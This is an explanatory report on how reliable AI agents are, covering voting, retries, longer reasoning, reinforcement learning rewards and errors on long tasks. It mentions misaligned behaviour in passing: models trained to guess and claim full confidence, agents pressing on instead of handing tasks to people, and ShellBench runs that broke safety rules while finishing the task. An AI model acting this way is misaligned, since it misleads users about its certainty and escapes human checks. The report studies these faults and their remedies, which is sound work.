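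Coding agents have a lot to gain from better selection among their attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents on work beyond fixing reported bugs, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts was two to three times the share they solved all three times. A checker that could pick out the successful attempt could make agents dependable on many of those tasks. But someone has to build a checker for each kind of work, so the general method of running more attempts depends here on targeted work.

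### Longer reasoning helps with text more than with images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. Most of the researchers were at Google DeepMind. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Others involve sorting a list or following a spelling rule. The models had no tools, so the results reflect the models themselves rather than any scaffold.

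The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill using different names, wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and solved at least one question in every family. Their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 69% of questions correctly on a single attempt but had a family pass^4 of 19%.

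A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, where voting could not help. The other half came from questions where a model's results varied, where voting could help.

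Voting among different models wouldn't necessarily help either, because they often fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

Kelly and colleagues also ran each model at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort they tested. The table gives family pass^4 at both levels for eight of the models, along with the average length of their reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies count tokens differently, so the lengths are comparable only within a company.

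| Model | All questions, low → highest effort | Maths and rule-following | Vision | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% | 14 → 204 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 68.7% → 86.9% | 57.2% → 96.0% | 84.3% → 81.7% | 15 → 274 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% → 83.4% | 91.7% → 92.5% | 75.4% → 73.9% | 65 → 382 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% | 29 → 6,616 |
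| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% → 85.8% | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% | 787 → 9,852 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2% → 68.9% | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% | 601 → 13,775 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% → 73.7% | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% | 125 → 2,951 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% → 67.6% | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% | 32 → 6,340 |

More reasoning raised the overall score of 16 of the 18 models, often by more than 15 points. This is strong evidence that a general method can improve reliability. But the gains varied widely by type of question. Averaged over the 18 models, family pass^4 rose by 23 points on maths and rule-following and by less than 4 on vision. Counting objects in a picture improved by only 2 points. Eight models scored lower on vision at the highest effort, though most of the drops were small. The largest, 14 points for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, could be partly due to chance, because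 the vision score is based on only 51 families.

Extra reasoning almost eliminated the variation between GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts, but did not increase the share of questions it could solve. At low effort, it solved 97.9% of individual questions at least once in four attempts, but only 90.7% on all four. At the highest effort, it solved 97.9% at least once and 97.5% on all four. Nearly all of its remaining errors were on questions it failed in all four attempts, so further attempts would help little.

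Across the 18 models, visual mistakes, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Reasoning doesn't help, probably because it starts from what the model has already perceived. If the model has counted four mugs where there are five, careful logic will still lead to the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues conclude that better reliability will require stronger visual perception and more robustness to small changes, as well as more computation. That favours targeted work, although training on far more images, a fairly general method, might also improve perception.

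The test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had got wrong. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models get on the full test. Nobody gave the raters all four variants several times each, so we don't know what their family pass^4 would be.

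### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning lowers accuracy in some tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it hardly reasoned, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

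Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A small, targeted change to the prompt, adding a few examples of real students with their grades, largely corrected this.

The researchers tested reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they varied how much reasoning they asked the model to do. In the second, they set no amount and compared the shorter and longer of five answers to each question. The second method often showed larger drops in accuracy. On the fruit question with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But this method gives weaker evidence that reasoning does harm, because a model may reason for longer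 when an attempt is already going badly. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) that shorter answers are more accurate on average.

Hägele and colleagues studied how longer reasoning changes the kind of errors models make, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They took at least 30 samples per question on most tasks and calculated "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, in a coding test, with the number of actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both sets of attempts had similar accuracy. But when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Here too, long reasoning may be a sign of incoherence more than a cause of it.

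A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence rises. Suppose its error from variance falls from 10 units to 6, and its error from bias falls from 10 to 2. Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 75%, even though its total error falls from 20 units to 8. The remaining errors are also mostly of the type that voting can remove. When an agent's attempts use few resources and can be undone, incoherent failures are easier to deal with than consistent ones.

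Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on current models is indirect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, no model got significantly worse overall with more reasoning, so harm from overthinking now looks like the exception on simple questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Those limits don't apply to every newer model, since Gemini 4 Neon averaged almost 10,000 tokens on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions without doing significantly worse. Even in 2025, Gema and colleagues found no harm from overthinking on standard arithmetic tests.

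One of the older faults persists. Gema and colleagues noticed that when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, models tried to solve the paradox. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model missed the detail that had changed and either answered the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Newer results also fit the findings on incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* are nearly all consistent. On the harder office tasks in *Claw-Eval*, newer models had a wider gap between the tasks they could solve once and those they could solve every time. Neither test separated bias from variance the way Hägele and colleagues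 did, so the match is only suggestive.

### Actions that can't be undone

Voting, selection and retries all need several attempts from the same starting point. An agent can throw away a bad version of a program more easily than it can take back a refund.

Suppose an agent receives 100 refund requests, has an 80% chance of handling each one correctly on any attempt, and retries until it succeeds. Every customer will get the right refund, but the agent will also have sent about 25 wrong ones, compared with 20 if it had tried each request once. Its pass@k wouldn't reflect those wrong refunds. Hägele and colleagues likewise describe averaging over attempts as impractical for agents that act in the world, because their actions usually can't be undone.

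One partial solution is to let the agent practise in a copy of the real system and carry out only the attempt that passes a check. This works for software and databases, but less well when the outcome depends on how a customer replies. Another is to spend the computation before the agent acts, by having it reason for longer or vote on the next action, and then take that action once.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested voting before each action in the Beer Game, a simulation used for teaching in business schools. Four agents play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every agent decides how much beer to order from the next agent up the chain, and deliveries typically take two weeks. In 30 runs with identical customer demand, the agents' orders differed from run to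 run, and the differences grew over the weeks and towards the factory. Choosing each order by a vote over 10 or even 100 samples didn't stabilise the orders.

Long and colleagues blame both the agents' poor strategy, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and forgetting about beer already on its way, and the small variation that voting leaves in each order. That variation changes the stock levels, which change the next decision, and the differences build up. Poor strategy alone can't explain the result, since an agent with a fixed bad strategy would place the same bad orders in every run. The agents ran on Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, and a stronger model's votes might have agreed more often. Still, the result shows that voting can fail even when an agent votes before every action.

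### What the extra computation costs

Five votes take about five times as much computation as one answer. An agent can reduce this by stopping as soon as three votes agree, which gives exactly the same result as counting all five. If each vote is 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question, the agent needs 3.6 votes on average. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so they need not take longer than a single one, whereas longer reasoning makes the user wait.

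Retries use the most computation on the tasks where the final answers are least reliable. With the checker described above, which accepts 10% of wrong answers, an agent needs 1.6 attempts on average for a task it solves 60% of the time. For a task it solves 10% of the time, it needs 5.3 attempts, and the answer it ends up with is correct only slightly more than half the time. Hariri and colleagues point out that a fair accounting should also include the checker's computation, which studies leave out when they report only the number of attempts. Some selection methods compare every pair of answers, which takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 answers.

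Long reasoning can also reach the token limit before the model finishes. In tests by Hariri and colleagues, one open model reached the limit of 81,920 tokens on 16% of its answers at high effort and on none at low effort. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its limit on only 2% of answers, but these were spread over 15% of the families, and a single one is enough to prevent a run of 16 correct answers.

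Returns from more reasoning diminish quickly on simple questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family pass^4 of 8% with no reasoning, 37% with about 1,000 tokens and 45% with about 3,500. Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many tokens at its highest effort as at low effort but did no better overall.

Switching to a newer model could improve reliability more than any of this. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 1,650 tokens per question and had a family pass^4 of 54%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached 69% at low effort with about 15 tokens per question, and 87% at its highest effort with fewer than 300. Most of that improvement must have come from changes to the model, since the newer one used far fewer tokens.

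## Does reinforcement learning make agents more reliable?

Reinforcement learning makes agents more consistent by raising their chance of success on each attempt. But the standard reward depends only on whether the result is right, so it also encourages guessing and gives agents no reason to report their confidence honestly. Changing the reward can correct much of both problems.

### How occasional success becomes regular success

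In each step of training with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at the same task, an automatic check scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A training run repeats this with new tasks for hundreds or thousands of steps.

A popular version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation (*LOGIGEN*, 2026). If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and these scores determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt.

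Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on a task from 30% to 90%, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) rises only from 97% to nearly 100%, but the chance that five attempts in a row succeed (pass^5) rises from 0.2% to 59%. The training saves some computation for a company that can check ten attempts and keep the best one, but it is far more useful to a company whose agent gets only one try at each refund.

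In *LOGIGEN*, reinforcement learning improved agents' success rates, but imitating a large number of good examples worked almost as well. The paper describes a system that generates customer-service tasks and checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. After imitating about 3,000 successful examples, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 62.7% of tasks in *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 79.5%. Imitating 20,000 examples without reinforcement learning gave 77.5%, and for a smaller model the two methods were level at about 72%.

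An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result, because none is better or worse than the group's average. If the agent solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, about 99% of its groups of eight will contain only failures.

The same thing happens when the model almost always succeeds. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups contain no failures. That share rises to 92% at a 99% success rate and to 99% at a 99.9% success rate. With each extra nine of reliability, the model therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to produce the same number of failures to learn from. Developers can save computation by concentrating on tasks the model still sometimes gets wrong, but they have to find those tasks first.

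### Does training add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

If training only reinforces what a model already does occasionally, it may make the model more dependable without letting it solve anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with a hundred or more. On one mathematics set, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one within 128 attempts.

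In one training run, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved.

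Yue and colleagues also looked at success rates on individual problems. Training had, in effect, made the agent less erratic. More problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a low one, such as 10% or 20%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

This is a drawback for anyone who relies on retries. If training lowers a task's success rate from 10% to zero, the chance of completing it in 20 attempts with a perfect checker falls from 88% to zero. The Princeton score for outcome consistency would still rise, from 0.64 to 1, because the agent fails every time.

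*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training concentrates existing abilities. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. But these problems were easy. A fairer test of new abilities would use problems that the original model almost never solves.

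The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training could narrow or widen that range. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a task Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

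Cheng and colleagues say their results broadly agree with *ProRL*, in that training tends to widen the range of problems a model can solve where that range starts out small. But they don't think this growth proves that the model has learned new strategies. Suppose a model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it only about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to once in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, so the problem looks newly solvable even though the model was already able to use the strategy.

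In a comparison of Qwen's strategies on 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original model's attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have used these strategies.

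In chess, researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move, so they can see more closely what reinforcement learning changes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started below 5% probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For all but the smallest model, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat.

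The training a model gets before reinforcement learning can matter a lot. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles. One learned to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to use either method at random. All three began with about 80% accuracy on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, while the model that knew both reached at least 95%. It had learned which method suited each puzzle, but none of the runs produced a new method.

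Combining known skills is a middle case between concentrating old abilities and adding new ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning helped models learn to combine functions they had previously seen only individually. But the training tasks have to require such combinations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on single insertions or deletions gave little or no help with tasks that mixed the two, while practice on the mixed tasks improved both.

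In agents that work through a computer's command line, reinforcement learning also seems to change which skills the agent uses on a given task while leaving its overall repertoire much the same. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that were rare before training stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together still did (a correlation of 0.83). But the set of skills the agent used on a given task changed considerably (a correlation of 0.27).

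Larger training runs may give different results. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that both single-attempt success and success within 16 attempts rose steadily during training, and describes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety. However, the measurements come from the training tasks, and 16 attempts are far fewer than the number at which Yue and colleagues saw the original models outperform the trained ones.

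The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly selects, refines and combines what a model can already do, and that it sometimes makes very rare solutions common. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training can't take a model beyond that edge by itself, because the model never solves the problems that most need new reasoning, which leaves no successful attempt to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum in which the model works up to hard problems in stages.

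The outcome of this dispute matters less for consistency than for original work. If an agent already knows how to handle a refund but only occasionally succeeds, the company just needs it to succeed regularly. In original work, a loss of variety could be a serious drawback.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Under the standard reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, however small p is.

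Group scoring makes the effect stronger. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and answers "I don't know" four times, guesses wrongly three times and guesses correctly once. The correct guess scores +2.65, and the other seven attempts each score −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, and strongly encourages the guess.

The tests that companies use to compare models reward guessing in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher on most tests. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

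Kalai and colleagues trace some of these errors to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but grading that rewards guesses discourages this. They recommend changing how the main tests are scored rather than adding more tests for false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench for programming and GPQA for science.

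A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 on average by answering, while one that picks at random from four options loses 2.

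The penalty rises quickly with the threshold, to 9 points at 90% and 99 points at 99%. Early in training, a model that solves only 30% of its tasks could avoid such large penalties by declining every task, and it would then have no successful attempts to learn from. A developer might therefore have to start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

Another option is to keep the reward for wrong answers at 0 and give the model a small reward, r, for admitting that it doesn't know. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when p is greater than r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this and found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

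For an agent, abstaining usually means asking a question or passing the task to a person. If the reward counts only completed tasks, the agent gets no credit for handing over a task when that is sensible, so it may learn to keep going instead.

### A reward for honest confidence

A developer may want to know how sure the model is as well as what it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

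c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p. That average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.4.

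A logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence also favours honest confidence, but because it has no upper limit, it can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a real attempt. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average about −0.31 if it stated its confidence honestly, but would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science.

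| Training | Accuracy | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Calibration error (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| **Six other tests, average** | | | |
| None (original model) | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

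The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The standard reward's results closely match those of a model that always reports 100% confidence. Such a model would have a discrimination of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, because it would be wrong 37% of the time. Its calibration error on the other tests would be 0.46. Standard training appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but the whole improvement could have come from higher accuracy. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models are often more poorly calibrated and more prone to false statements than the models they started from, including AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a test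 of whether models decline questions they can't answer.

The table also suggests that calibration improved more than discrimination in the Princeton results because agents became more accurate, rather than because companies deliberately trained them to be calibrated. The calibration reward improved both measures, so if companies had used it, discrimination should probably have risen too. But Damani and colleagues tested a small model on single questions, and the reward might work differently for agents that take many steps.

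The calibration reward doesn't teach a model to decline. If the model reports its confidence honestly, a guess with a 30% chance of being right still earns 0.09 on average, more than the zero it would earn by declining. Whoever uses the model has to decide how much confidence is enough. This can be useful because the threshold can vary by task. A company could let an agent answer routine questions at 80% confidence but require 99% before it deletes a file.

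### How far more training compute helps

Researchers disagree about the shape of the returns to reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the model's average success rate after training with computation C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the computation that brings half of the total gain. The researchers measured success on 1,000 problems kept out of training but similar to the training problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later survey, the study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Larger models, longer answers and larger batches of training problems raised performance at high levels of computation.

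The ceiling limits how reliable an agent can become through more training. If B is 1, each tenfold increase in computation beyond the midpoint cuts the remaining gap to the ceiling to about a tenth, which would add about one nine of reliability each time if the ceiling were 100%. If the ceiling were 95%, more training alone could not reach two nines (99%), and the developer would have to change something else, such as the model's size or the training data.

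Some newer results show no ceiling yet. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes "log-linear" gains over many thousands of training steps, meaning that each doubling of computation adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Meta reports the same pattern. These gains must eventually slow, because a success rate can't rise above 100%. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost log-linear, so researchers can tell the two apart only by training for longer.

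Cheng and colleagues tried this by fitting both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. When Qwen trained on mathematics alone, its average score stayed closer to the log-linear curve. When it trained on both mathematics and programming, the S-shaped curve was closer because progress slowed. Predictions were good for mathematics but less dependable for programming and planning.

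The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the model's pretraining. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining data improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It was therefore best to spend most of a small budget on pretraining and raise reinforcement learning's share as the budget grew. For the smallest model they tested, that share rose from 5% to 32%. They found a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a language model trained on mathematics.

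Toby Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his 2025 analysis of OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimates that matching the gain from using 100 times as much computation when a model runs takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning, but he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for on every task.

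Epoch AI replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the method has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so reasoning that is expensive now may become cheaper. Results from some newer models support this. GPT-6.2 Sol did better than its predecessor on simple questions while using far fewer tokens. Meta penalized long reasoning when training Muse Spark, which taught the model to solve problems in significantly fewer tokens on some tests. These examples show that better results don't always require longer reasoning, but not how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

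### Does the training carry over to tasks that are hard to check?

Much office work can't be checked automatically. A program can test whether an agent booked the right flight, but not whether it gave good career advice. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming also made models more reliable at such work, developers would need far fewer specially designed rewards.

Even among tasks with clear answers, gains from training on one subject carry over unevenly to others. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effect on other subjects depended on the model. After Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other tests. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every area.

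Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers, and that these preferences spread to tasks the model treats as similar. This helps when the new task needs the same strategies, but does harm when it needs one that training has suppressed. For example, a model that has learned to push through to a single final answer might become less likely to ask a customer what they meant.

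Meta reports steady gains on tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training, which shows the model did not just memorise answers. But new tasks can still resemble those used in training. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, standard training on HotpotQA raised accuracy by 23 points on similar questions and by less than one point on the six other tests.

Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions of its own model, for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them, rather than relying on skills to carry over from one area to another. Its reinforcement learning included signals from human preferences and safety policies, so people still had to decide what a good answer looked like. The company describes balancing helpfulness and safety as a key technical challenge.

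Calibration may carry over to new fields better than accuracy does. On the six tests outside the model's training, Damani and colleagues' calibration reward cut the original model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.21. One targeted reward therefore helped in several fields without separate work on each. The error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA, so a company can't assume that a model's confidence will be accurate in a new field. All of these tests have known answers, and it is harder to check a model's confidence when the right answer is uncertain.

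### Which parts of reliability need a different reward

The standard reward directly improves consistency on tasks that a model can sometimes solve. Improving predictability requires a reward that depends on the model's stated confidence, since a model can otherwise earn the full reward while claiming to be certain about everything.

Robustness depends more on how varied the training conditions are than on the reward. *LOGIGEN* trained agents with a language model that played the customer. Agents trained with a very predictable simulated customer earned higher rewards in training but did worse on *τ²-bench* than agents trained with a more varied one, because they had adapted to the simulator's habits rather than to customers in general. Deliberately varying the wording or breaking tools during training is a targeted way to avoid this.

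Training an agent to be safe requires a reward that depends on its actions as well as the result. In *ShellBench*, about one in ten otherwise correct runs broke a safety rule. A reward based only on the result would have reinforced those runs, including the step that broke the rule.

*LOGIGEN* describes one remedy. Its database rejects any change that breaks a business rule, and training lowers the score of the step that attempted it, even if the agent later completes the task. Training also penalises steps that move the database further from the correct final state. Agents trained this way completed more tasks than agents trained with ordinary GRPO, and the smaller model learned noticeably faster. So penalising bad steps need not make an agent less capable. But the penalty works only for rules written into the database, so a company would have to add its own rules before it could train an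 agent to follow them.

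## Can agents finish long tasks despite small error rates?

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends on how often it makes mistakes and on what happens after them. If errors were independent and any single error ruined the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Agents would then need tiny error rates to do long work. But neither assumption is generally true. Agents do better than this calculation predicts when they repair their mistakes, and worse when their mistakes lead to more mistakes.

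The same arithmetic means that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would show the move from 99% to 99.9% as a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can now do tasks ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if the error rate per step keeps falling by the same proportion each year, task length grows exponentially.

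### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

A coding agent that runs its tests will often notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unfixed error, and the agent completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time. The fixes take extra work, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

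The number of steps can also be a poor guide to risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. In those two actions, the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An agent that was 99% accurate on each of them would get both right 98% of the time, however many mistakes it made in the other 96.

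Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and told them which words to look up at each turn. The models only had to find the numbers and keep a running total, so they needed no plan of their own, but their accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, and the models made more errors when more of those answers were wrong. Larger models had the same problem. Reasoning before each answer largely removed it, although probably nobody had designed that general method to fix this fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarizes such experiments and reports that Qwen3's accuracy stayed relatively stable at turn 100 when it reasoned first.

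A long task may also be harder from the start. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths, one twice the other. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate in the longer version on the steps that both versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on short tasks may therefore get a smaller share right on long ones.

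### Does an agent have a half-life?

The best-known measurements of how agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents often finish much faster.

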